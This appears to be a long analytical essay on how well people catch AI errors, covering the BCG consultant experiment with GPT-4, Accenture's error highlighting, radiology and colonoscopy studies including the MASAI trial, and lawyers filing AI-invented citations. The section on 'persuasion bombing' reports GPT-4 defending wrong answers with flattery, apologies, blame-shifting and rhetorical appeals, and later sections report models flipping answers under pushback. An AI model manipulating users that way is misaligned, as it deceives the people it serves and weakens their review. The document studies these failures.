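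Training did help slightly on the shoe tasks. Graders gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to work done without AI, 5.7 to work done with GPT-4, and 5.9 to work done with GPT-4 after training. The gain from training was statistically significant (p = 0.014 to 0.049). When footwear design experts graded the same answers, the gain was slightly smaller and borderline significant.

These results come from GPT-4 as it was in spring 2023, and the researchers expected that a later model might be able to do any given task that GPT-4 failed. They tested a single case, chosen so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment does not show how often AI misleads consultants at work. It is still useful evidence of what skilled people do when a fluent answer is wrong and they have the documents to correct it.

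### What the training covered

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes the training as a "prompt engineering overview" of videos and documents on effective ways to use the tool. Based on that description alone, the result would be weak evidence about whether learning AI's limits helps people, because a lesson on writing prompts may not cover those limits.

BCG's own report, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), describes the training in more detail. The session lasted about 30 minutes. Participants heard about good practice, saw it applied to a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on the case they had just solved without it. Those assigned to the business case also learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems. They saw an example of it failing at reasoning and were warned not to rely on it heavily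 for such work. The two descriptions are compatible because the consultants had a lesson in prompting that included a warning about limits.

The experiment is therefore relevant to the claim that teaching people about AI's limits fails, but it does not test that claim separately, because the trained group received the warning, the prompting advice and the practice together. Perhaps the warning made consultants a little more careful while the practice made them more willing to use GPT-4's answers. If GPT-4 did well on the practice case, the session may have taught more trust than caution. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a fourth group that received only the warning.

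The warning was also general. A consultant can know that GPT-4 can fail at reasoning without realising that it has misread the Kleding figures. To find the error, she would have to compare its recommendation with the interviews. A course could teach that as a procedure and have people practise it on wrong answers.

In BCG's report, Candelon and colleagues go too far when they write that participants who knew GPT-4 might be wrong "did not challenge its output". Of the 125 trained consultants, 75 recommended the right brand. Those 75 must have overruled GPT-4, guided it to a better answer or worked the case out for themselves. Candelon and colleagues are more careful elsewhere, writing that the result does not mean all training is ineffective, and that effective training will probably need to directly address the biases that lead people to over-rely on AI.

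### Did training make the consultants overconfident?

Candelon and colleagues suggest that consultants did worse after the training because it made them overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Consistent with this, trained consultants finished the business case about five minutes sooner than untrained consultants who also used GPT-4 (p = 0.022), perhaps because they felt less need to check its output.

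Learning to write prompts may also just make people faster, but the shoe tasks give little support to this explanation. On those tasks, trained consultants took about four minutes longer than untrained ones to reach the last question, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes overconfidence a somewhat more plausible explanation, but testing it would require data on how confident the consultants were in their answers, which neither publication reports.

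Better prompting could also explain the result, even if the consultants' confidence didn't change. If trained consultants got longer and better-argued answers from GPT-4, they had more persuasive reasons to accept the wrong brand. Many participants told the researchers informally that they found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing. The trained group's notes scored highest for coherence, although their lead over the other GPT-4 group fell just short of statistical significance.

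Another possibility is that training led people to use more of GPT-4's output on every task. That would improve the shoe plans, where the output was good, and spoil more of the brand recommendations, where it was bad. Similarly, the car buyers who saw a richer display followed more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong.

These explanations call for different training. An overconfident consultant needs to see how many errors she missed. A consultant who finds GPT-4's argument convincing might do better to read the interviews and write down her own view before she opens the chat.

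Skill at the job also mattered. Consultants who had solved the similar case at the start were about 11 points more likely to get the Kleding case right, and those who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely. Each difference is about as large as the gap between trained and untrained users, but both are correlations and may reflect other traits of the consultants.

How consultants divided the work with GPT-4 may have mattered too. In an article for Fortune (2026), members of the research team sort the consultants who used it on this case into three types. The most accurate were the "centaurs", who kept control of the analysis and used their own judgment to evaluate the AI's contributions. More than a quarter were "self-automators", who handed the work over to the model. The consultants chose how to work, though, so the most able ones may simply have been more likely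 to keep control.

### What GPT-4 replied when consultants questioned it

Some consultants did question GPT-4's recommendation, and its replies often made the case for the same answer again. Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and four colleagues studied the chat logs and named this pattern "persuasion bombing". Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes how the replies changed as a consultant kept pushing:

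- GPT-4 restated its recommendation with more statistics and other supporting information.
- If the consultant pushed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion.
- If she still objected, it combined a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with her.

The researchers sorted the tactics into the three classical categories of rhetoric. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologising for an error while treating it as minor, showing calculations, and shifting the blame, for example by telling the consultant that she had not supplied financial data. Appeals to logic (logos) included precise-looking figures and new comparisons that supported the original answer. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included agreeing with the consultant's assessment and using "we" to describe the work as shared. According to MIT Sloan Management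 Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, GPT-4 also produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. This extra material may leave a reviewer with many more claims to check.

Published accounts disagree about the number of consultants. Walsh gives 72, while Thomas Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. The 244 are all the consultants who had GPT-4 for the business case, 125 with training and 119 without. MIT Sloan also uses this number in describing the study of centaurs and self-automators. The 72 are probably the consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answer in the chat, since Walsh describes them as having attempted to validate its output. Skills4Good AI, which sells training in checking AI output, counts 132 such attempts, just under two per person.

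Walsh also reports 4,339 prompts. These probably came from all 244 consultants, at about 18 each, because the 72 alone would have had to type about 60 each in roughly half an hour.

On this reading, about 70% of the consultants with GPT-4 never challenged its answer in the chat. They may still have checked it against the interviews and the spreadsheet.

The study documents what GPT-4 wrote, but not how much difference its replies made. To measure that, researchers would have to compare consultants who received these replies with others who received plain ones. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but the chat logs don't support a claim that broad. A reviewer with the source documents and time to read them does not depend on the model's reply.

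Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may not have a correct answer. He adds that a student might also defend her approach against a professor, and that LLMs imitate how people respond when someone asks them to validate an answer. However, 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand, which is hard to reconcile with his doubt about a correct answer.

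His comparison with a student is fairer. Users need a model to defend correct answers, and one that drops every answer under pressure is useless as an adviser. A model should be judged on whether it drops wrong answers more often than right ones when challenged.

### Newer models often give way

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested later models on questions with known answers and measured how often they changed their answers over three rounds of pushback. When the pushback only repeated the opposing view, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed an average of 78% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. When it cited evidence, they changed 86% and 41%. A group of smaller models with downloadable weights changed 76% of their right answers after repetition alone.

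In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), the model DeepSeek-V3 changed 60% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones when the user asked whether it was sure. When the user told it casually that its answer was wrong, it changed 97% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right ones.

These models had the opposite fault to the one in the BCG chats, although neither test repeated the consultants' study. The questions had short, definite answers, and no professional had to decide what to do with the replies. Developers have since released newer models. Still, challenging a model in the chat is a poor check in both cases. A reviewer who asks GPT-4 about a wrong brand may get a stronger argument for it, while one who casually contradicts DeepSeek-V3 will often get agreement whether or not she is right.

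The BCG researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, which in the Kleding case meant opening the interview notes. According to Walsh, they also advise training employees to recognise the persuasive tactics and to ask the model for neutral, academic answers. They recommend that organisations use separate "judge agents", LLM systems that criticise another model's output. Like the traffic-light display for doctors, judge agents are less useful against errors that the models share.

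*Challenging the Evaluator* recommends opening a new session and asking the model to evaluate the competing answers there. This removes the pressure of the earlier conversation, but it is still not an independent check.

### Highlighting possible errors at Accenture

MIT researchers and Accenture, another large consultancy, tried to make people check more by marking the parts of a text that needed attention. Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that 140 of the firm's research professionals took part. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the experiment in detail.

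Each participant wrote two executive summaries of company profiles within 70 hours. They received text from ChatGPT along with the prompts that had produced it, could use as much of it as they liked, and could consult any other source. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

- Full highlighting marked text that matched the prompt and reliable sources in purple and possibly untrue statements in orange. Information that the prompt had included but ChatGPT had left out appeared below the text in blue.
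- Error highlighting used only the orange and blue marks.
- The control version had no highlighting.

The control group missed more errors than the groups with highlighting, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. It also noticed only 17% of the information that ChatGPT had left out, compared with 48% for full highlighting and 54% for error highlighting. The groups with highlighting still missed about half of the omitted items, even though the blue marks listed them directly under the text.

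People with full highlighting took 43% longer than the control group on the first summary and 61% longer on the second. With error highlighting, the difference in time was not statistically significant. The purple marks therefore seem to have slowed people down without helping them find more missing information. Marking only what may be wrong looks like the better design, at least for a task that normally takes an hour or two.

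The tool was hypothetical, and people had helped to produce the highlighting. A real tool would sometimes mark a true statement in orange or leave a false one unmarked. The researchers planted some unmarked errors, so the experiment could have shown how readers cope with them. But the results in MIT Sloan Management Review do not distinguish marked errors from unmarked ones, so it is unclear whether the colours made people read the whole text more carefully or only directed them to the coloured parts. If the colours only directed them to those parts, wider use of highlighting could increase omission errors.

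The results also do not include the false rejection rate or the absolute number of errors that people missed, so they do not give a catch rate. They do show that changing the document can help people find problems without a training course. Participants' final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, so most of what they left uncorrected would have reached the reader.

After the task, people in all three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they were more aware of the types of errors to look for. In Beth Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline, the MIT researcher on the project, interprets this as a sign of overconfidence. But a participant who had found errors because they were orange could truthfully answer that she had learned nothing new about what to look for. To test for overconfidence, the researchers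 could have asked participants how many errors they thought they had missed and compared their answers with the real numbers. The same question would have helped at BCG, where the overconfidence explanation was also a guess.

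## Radiologists and endoscopists working with AI

Radiologists have worked for decades with software that marks suspicious areas on an image, much as the tool at Accenture marked doubtful sentences. Two results from breast screening seem to conflict. In a laboratory study that used deliberately wrong suggestions, radiologists usually gave a wrong rating when the software did. In a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it, and radiologists did just over half as much reading.

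### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

Radiologists rate mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on a standard scale, BI-RADS, which helps doctors decide what to do next. A rating of 1 or 2 means that nothing looks like cancer, 3 is borderline, and 4 or 5 means that something looks suspicious.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The system was simulated, which let the researchers control whether each suggestion was right. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

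| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. The false rejection rate is 100% minus the middle column, and was between 18% and 20% in all three groups. Among inexperienced radiologists the two rates were almost equal, which suggests that they could hardly tell wrong suggestions from right ones. This somewhat understates their ability, because someone who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category does not count as having caught the error. Among the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, the catch rate was about 28 points higher than the false rejection rate, but they still gave the wrong rating more than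 half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is the difference between scores with right suggestions and scores with wrong ones. Right suggestions probably helped, so the fall probably overstates how much wrong ones hurt compared with working alone. For example, an inexperienced radiologist who would have scored 60% without AI would have gained about 20 points from right suggestions and lost about 40 from wrong ones.

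In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. He concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening. Some of the wrong ratings might have made no difference to a patient, since a radiologist who confuses a 1 with a 2 still reports nothing suspicious.

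In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these safeguards. Accountability may be hard to impose, since formal accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in the 1998 simulator study.

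### Trainees and specialists

Knowing the subject seems to protect people better when they can compare the AI's conclusion with findings they already have. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested this, in effect, in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) 15 invented breast cases, each with a written description of the images and an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates the residents saw were wrong, by at least 33 percentage points.

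Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the junior residents.

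The senior residents' extra training was in breast imaging, not in AI's limits. They had also spent more years in medicine, and each group had only ten residents, so the rotation may not explain the difference. The senior residents still resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch's specialists did, probably in part because the written cases stated what the images showed. A resident who knew what those findings meant could see that the estimate did not fit, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to find and interpret the signs themselves.

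Experience also helped with real images in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 scans of brain arteries for aneurysms (bulges in the artery wall), with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. The figures were 60.0% and 46.7% for moderately experienced readers, and 63.3% both times for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but this study did have an unaided baseline, so it measures the harm from the false flags directly.

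A reader who changes her mind after seeing AI output is not always showing automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents explained why they had revised their mammogram ratings. Some said the AI had pointed out something they missed, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

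An eye-tracking study examined omission errors rather than the commission errors that false flags cause. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammograms with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, for the cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, but it examined the type of error that matters most when a screening programme uses AI to decide which mammograms need less attention.

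### How the MASAI trial divided the work

Researchers led by Kristina Lång at Lund University made that decision in the Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with an AI system called Transpara. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023).

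Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of mammograms would receive each score. The score decided how many radiologists read the mammogram and what they saw:

| Risk score | Readers | What the radiologist saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
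| Top 1% or so | Two | The same, plus an "extra high risk" flag |

The radiologist knew the AI's score from the start, but saw its marks only after she had read the image herself and switched them on. She then cleared the woman, recalled her for further tests, or referred a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. If a mammogram had the extra-high-risk flag, she was instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

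Only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, so more than nine in ten had a single reader. Only radiologists with over two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. In both groups, when a mammogram had two readers, the second could see the first's conclusions, so the second reading was not fully independent. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. A second reader may therefore repeat a colleague's mistake as well as the software's.

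### More cancers found, with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) added the cancers that appeared later.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
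| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalled but no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result met that test. The 44% cut in reading first appeared in the interim results for about 80,000 women, and the full trial confirmed it.

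Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the gain came mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and only slightly from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, some of the additional cancers might have been found only after the next screening, or never. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early-stage (in situ) cancers, which is reassuring, but the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

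### Why the laboratory and the trial can both be right

Dratsch's radiologists received an answer that they could copy. Those in MASAI received a risk score, and a high score was usually a false alarm. Screening found cancer in at most 338 (9%) of the 3,800 mammograms that scored 10. Radiologists had to get used to overruling the software, and they did, recalling only 38.9% of the women with an extra-high-risk flag despite their instructions. They could also learn from their mistakes, because every woman they recalled had further tests.

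The software's misses were much rarer. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version of Transpara in which mammograms scoring 10 included 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers. If those shares held in MASAI, the roughly 49,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 contained about 80 to 90 cancers, fewer than two per 1,000. Nobody could have caught all of these, because some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram. In the laboratory, by contrast, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong.

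The scores also showed radiologists where to concentrate. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", which should make readers more alert when cancer is likely and less inclined to raise false alarms when it is not. On the same assumption about the scores, about one in 13 of the mammograms that scored 10 contained a cancer found at screening, compared with one in 157 across all the women screened with AI. The prevalence effect suggests that radiologists will miss a smaller share of the cancers in the group that scored 10, but a larger share in the low-risk group, where cancer is even rarer than usual and only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

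Second readers can explain only part of the contrast between the laboratory and MASAI results. In the laboratory each radiologist's rating was final, while in MASAI a colleague might correct a mistake on a high-risk mammogram. But the women screened without AI always had two readers, so second readers cannot explain why screening with AI did better.

The two studies also measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues counted what happened after single wrong suggestions, whereas MASAI counted all the cancers that the whole process found or missed. AI can make readers worse at finding the cancers it misses and still improve the total. Suppose it flags 90 cancers out of 100:

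| Of 100 cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that the AI flags | 67 | 76 |
| 10 that the AI misses | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 74 | 80 |

The figures in the last line are close to MASAI's sensitivity in each group. The 7 and the 4 come from the eye-tracking study, and the other numbers are invented. The example shows that even a drop as steep as the one in that study would be compatible with MASAI's result, because it would affect so few cancers.

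How the AI fits into the work probably matters too. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to screening raised cancer detection by only 4% to 5%. Those programmes used different software and presented its findings to radiologists differently. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because a radiologist can quickly check a marked area by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits the American trial in which GPT-4 gave doctors no significant help.

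Studies still seldom report results for a whole process. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. About 86% reported positive results, but most measured short-term performance on a task, and relatively few measured what happened to patients.

### What MASAI does not show about catching errors

MASAI did not plant errors in the AI's output, so it did not measure how often radiologists catch them. The low recall rate for flagged mammograms shows that radiologists rejected many false alarms, but it does not show how many cancers they also dismissed. The published totals also omit how often a single reader found a cancer that Transpara had scored as low risk. That number would show whether human oversight was working where the programme relied on it most.

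The researchers may be able to supply it. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (2026), Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the same software on the mammograms of the women screened without AI. They can then compare how radiologists read low-risk and high-risk mammograms with and without the scores. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

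It is also unclear which part of the procedure produced the benefit, because the trial introduced the scores, the marks and the single readings together. All the reading took place at one unit in Malmö, where 16 radiologists, most with more than five years' experience, used one AI system. A programme with less experienced readers could do worse, because wrong advice misled inexperienced readers much more easily in the laboratory. The trial did not compare readers with different amounts of training in AI's limits.

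### Detection after doctors got used to AI

A doctor can catch the AI's misses only if she can still find disease without its help. A 2025 study from Poland, led by Krzysztof Budzyń, raised the possibility that this skill declines. It looked at colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one.

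Sánchez describes how four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopy, though their endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

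The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may already have been falling. Seasonal differences are also possible, since each period covered only three months. The fall in detection remained after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.69), but adjustment can account only for differences the researchers had data on.

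Even if the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. An endoscopist used to the AI's prompts may search less carefully when they are switched off, but still be as able to recognise an adenoma as before. A reminder might then be enough to restore her performance, whereas a real loss of skill would require practice. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations or show how long the effect lasts.

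Sánchez searched four databases, most recently in August 2026, and found no other study that directly measured a loss of skill. His search was not exhaustive, so a replication may exist, but for now the Polish result is best treated as an early warning.

AI helps endoscopists find more adenomas while it is switched on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, it raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas overall while its endoscopists became worse at spotting the ones that the software misses. Its ordinary detection rate would not reveal this decline, because it would include the adenomas found with the AI's help.

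One way to detect such a decline is to record what people find before they see the AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a proposal that radiologists first read each image unaided and write down their impression. This would keep them in practice, and the hospital could calculate a catch rate from real patients by comparing their notes with the AI's output and the final diagnosis.

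MASAI's radiologists kept in practice because they regularly read mammograms without AI. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to use it. They would lose that practice in a screening programme that used AI for every woman. Subtracting the trial's interim figures from its final ones gives a rough check on whether their unaided reading got worse during the trial. Without AI, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women among the first 40,000 and 4.6 among the remaining 13,000 or so. With AI, the rate rose from 6.1 to 7.2. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, though Hernström and colleagues think the rise may reflect radiologists learning to use AI.

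## Lawyers who filed citations that AI had invented

Since 2023, courts have dealt with hundreds of filings in which lawyers relied on material that AI had invented. A lawyer can look up whether a court decision exists, whereas a radiologist can study a mammogram carefully and still be unsure whether it shows a cancer. The filings show how often a check can fail even when it is easy and the people responsible know how to do it.

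The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. The claimant's lawyers had only a limited subscription to legal databases, so they used ChatGPT to find precedents. They cited at least six cases that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

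### How an invented case reaches a judge

An LLM trained on many citations can invent one in the correct form, including a volume and page number, without retrieving any document. If a lawyer pastes it into her draft, colleagues who read the draft for its argument see an ordinary citation that supports the point, so they have no obvious reason to look up the case. A lawyer then signs the document, which in US federal courts certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The first person to look for the case may be the opposing lawyer or the judge.

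To check a citation, a lawyer searches a legal database for the volume and page, confirms that the right case is there, and reads the passage. Google Scholar, CourtListener and Justia make this free. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod notes that the citation for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the fake cases in *Mata*, led to a different case. She was writing in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Someone who ran this search every time would catch nearly all wholly invented cases and reject very few real ones. The main complication is that free sites lack some unpublished decisions, so a failed search there needs a second check.

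Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both imported its text, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days. Until then, a lawyer who searched for the case could have found it and thought it was real.

Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case passes a database search even if it does not support the lawyer's argument. In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. One misstatement was that an earlier court had reversed a penalty in *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, when it had upheld it. A search would have found *Lewis*, but the lawyer would have had to read it to discover the mistake. Elrod writes that the problem now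 often takes this form, which is harder to recognise than a fake case.

Some errors don't involve case law. In *Fletcher*, the brief also misquoted the other side's brief. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony for an appeal. A lawyer can catch invented testimony only by checking the trial record.

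### Counting the cases that courts noticed

Charlotin started his database in April 2025. It covers decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, as well as some in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 in late November 2026.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of the database that it downloaded on 12 October. It then held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. Of the American cases, 587 involved a lawyer:

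| Year of decision | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

(One of the 587 has no date.) These are not all sanctions, since the database also includes warnings and orders to explain an error.

The worldwide number of cases has fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and says he does not think there are that many cases, "all things considered". In February, Elrod had cited the same database as evidence that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

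The fall may be smaller than it looks, because cases seem to enter the database late. On 17 May it held 1,455 cases. Robert's figures imply that about 1,406 of the decisions now in it date from before April. If all of those were already there in May, the database held only 49 decisions from the second quarter about halfway through it, compared with 435 now. Charlotin must then have added many of that spring's decisions later, and he may do the same for the autumn. Courts also take months to rule. In *Fletcher*, about five months passed between the brief and the sanction, so the latest decisions partly reflect how lawyers were working in the spring.

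None of these counts gives an error rate. They leave out invented citations that nobody noticed, and those that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision. The number of filings that contain AI-written text is also unknown. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented cases among some 40 million American court cases since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, but the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI.

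AI use has clearly grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that start a civil case, in Santa Clara County, California. Signs of AI drafting appeared in almost none of those examined from 2022 but in more than a third of those from 2026. The estimate depends heavily on method, since one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. But with growth on anything like this scale, the number of cases with invented citations could rise even as the rate per AI-assisted filing fell. If AI-assisted filings increased tenfold while cases with invented citations doubled, that rate would have fallen by 80%.

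### Lawyers and people who represent themselves

People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American cases in Vaquill's count, or about 60%. The pattern seems similar in Britain. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes the Guardian as reporting that most such errors there in 2026 came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. A senior Crown prosecutor prompted the report by mistakenly citing a nonexistent case to the High Court.

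Lawyers account for about four in ten of the American cases, so legal training and professional duties do not reliably lead people to make a simple check. The split does not show whether legal training makes people more careful, because it also depends on how many people in each group use AI and how often judges write about their mistakes, and no one has those figures.

Lawyers and people who represent themselves also face different difficulties in checking citations. Anyone can search for a case name, but someone without legal training may not be able to tell whether a real decision supports her argument. Some cannot easily obtain the decision. One litigant told a New York court that he had no access to specialised legal resources, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). New York's state judges have not imposed large fines on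 people in his position, but the consequences have been harsher elsewhere. In June 2023, a week before the *Mata* ruling, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint over fake citations and ordered payment of the other side's costs.

Most of the lawyers caught worked alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025, involving 129 firms and government offices. Half (65) were lawyers practising alone, 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than 1,000. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

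These shares do not prove that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as made up mostly of small practices, so they would account for most of the list even if every firm were equally careful. To compare small and large firms fairly, she would need to know how many briefs each kind files with AI's help.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek, a legal news site, reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

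In its letter of apology to the court, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described the checks that should have prevented this. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, wrote that the firm had not followed its AI policies.

| Check | What the firm required | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lawyers complete two modules before they can use generative AI tools | Someone used AI output without following the rules |
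| Office manual | Lawyers independently check every answer and citation from AI | Invented and inaccurate material stayed in the motion |
| Citation review | The firm reviews legal citations in its filings | The review missed the AI errors and others that seem to be human |

The training covered the exact errors that occurred. It repeatedly warned about fabricated cases, misread authorities and inaccurate quotations, told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and described what had happened to lawyers who did not. The consultants at BCG, by contrast, had received only a general warning that GPT-4 could fail at reasoning.

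It is less clear whether the person who used the AI had absorbed those instructions. Dietderich did not identify that person or the tool, or say whether the people who reviewed the citations knew that AI had produced some of them. The reviewers should have found the errors either way, because a citation review compares each citation with its source.

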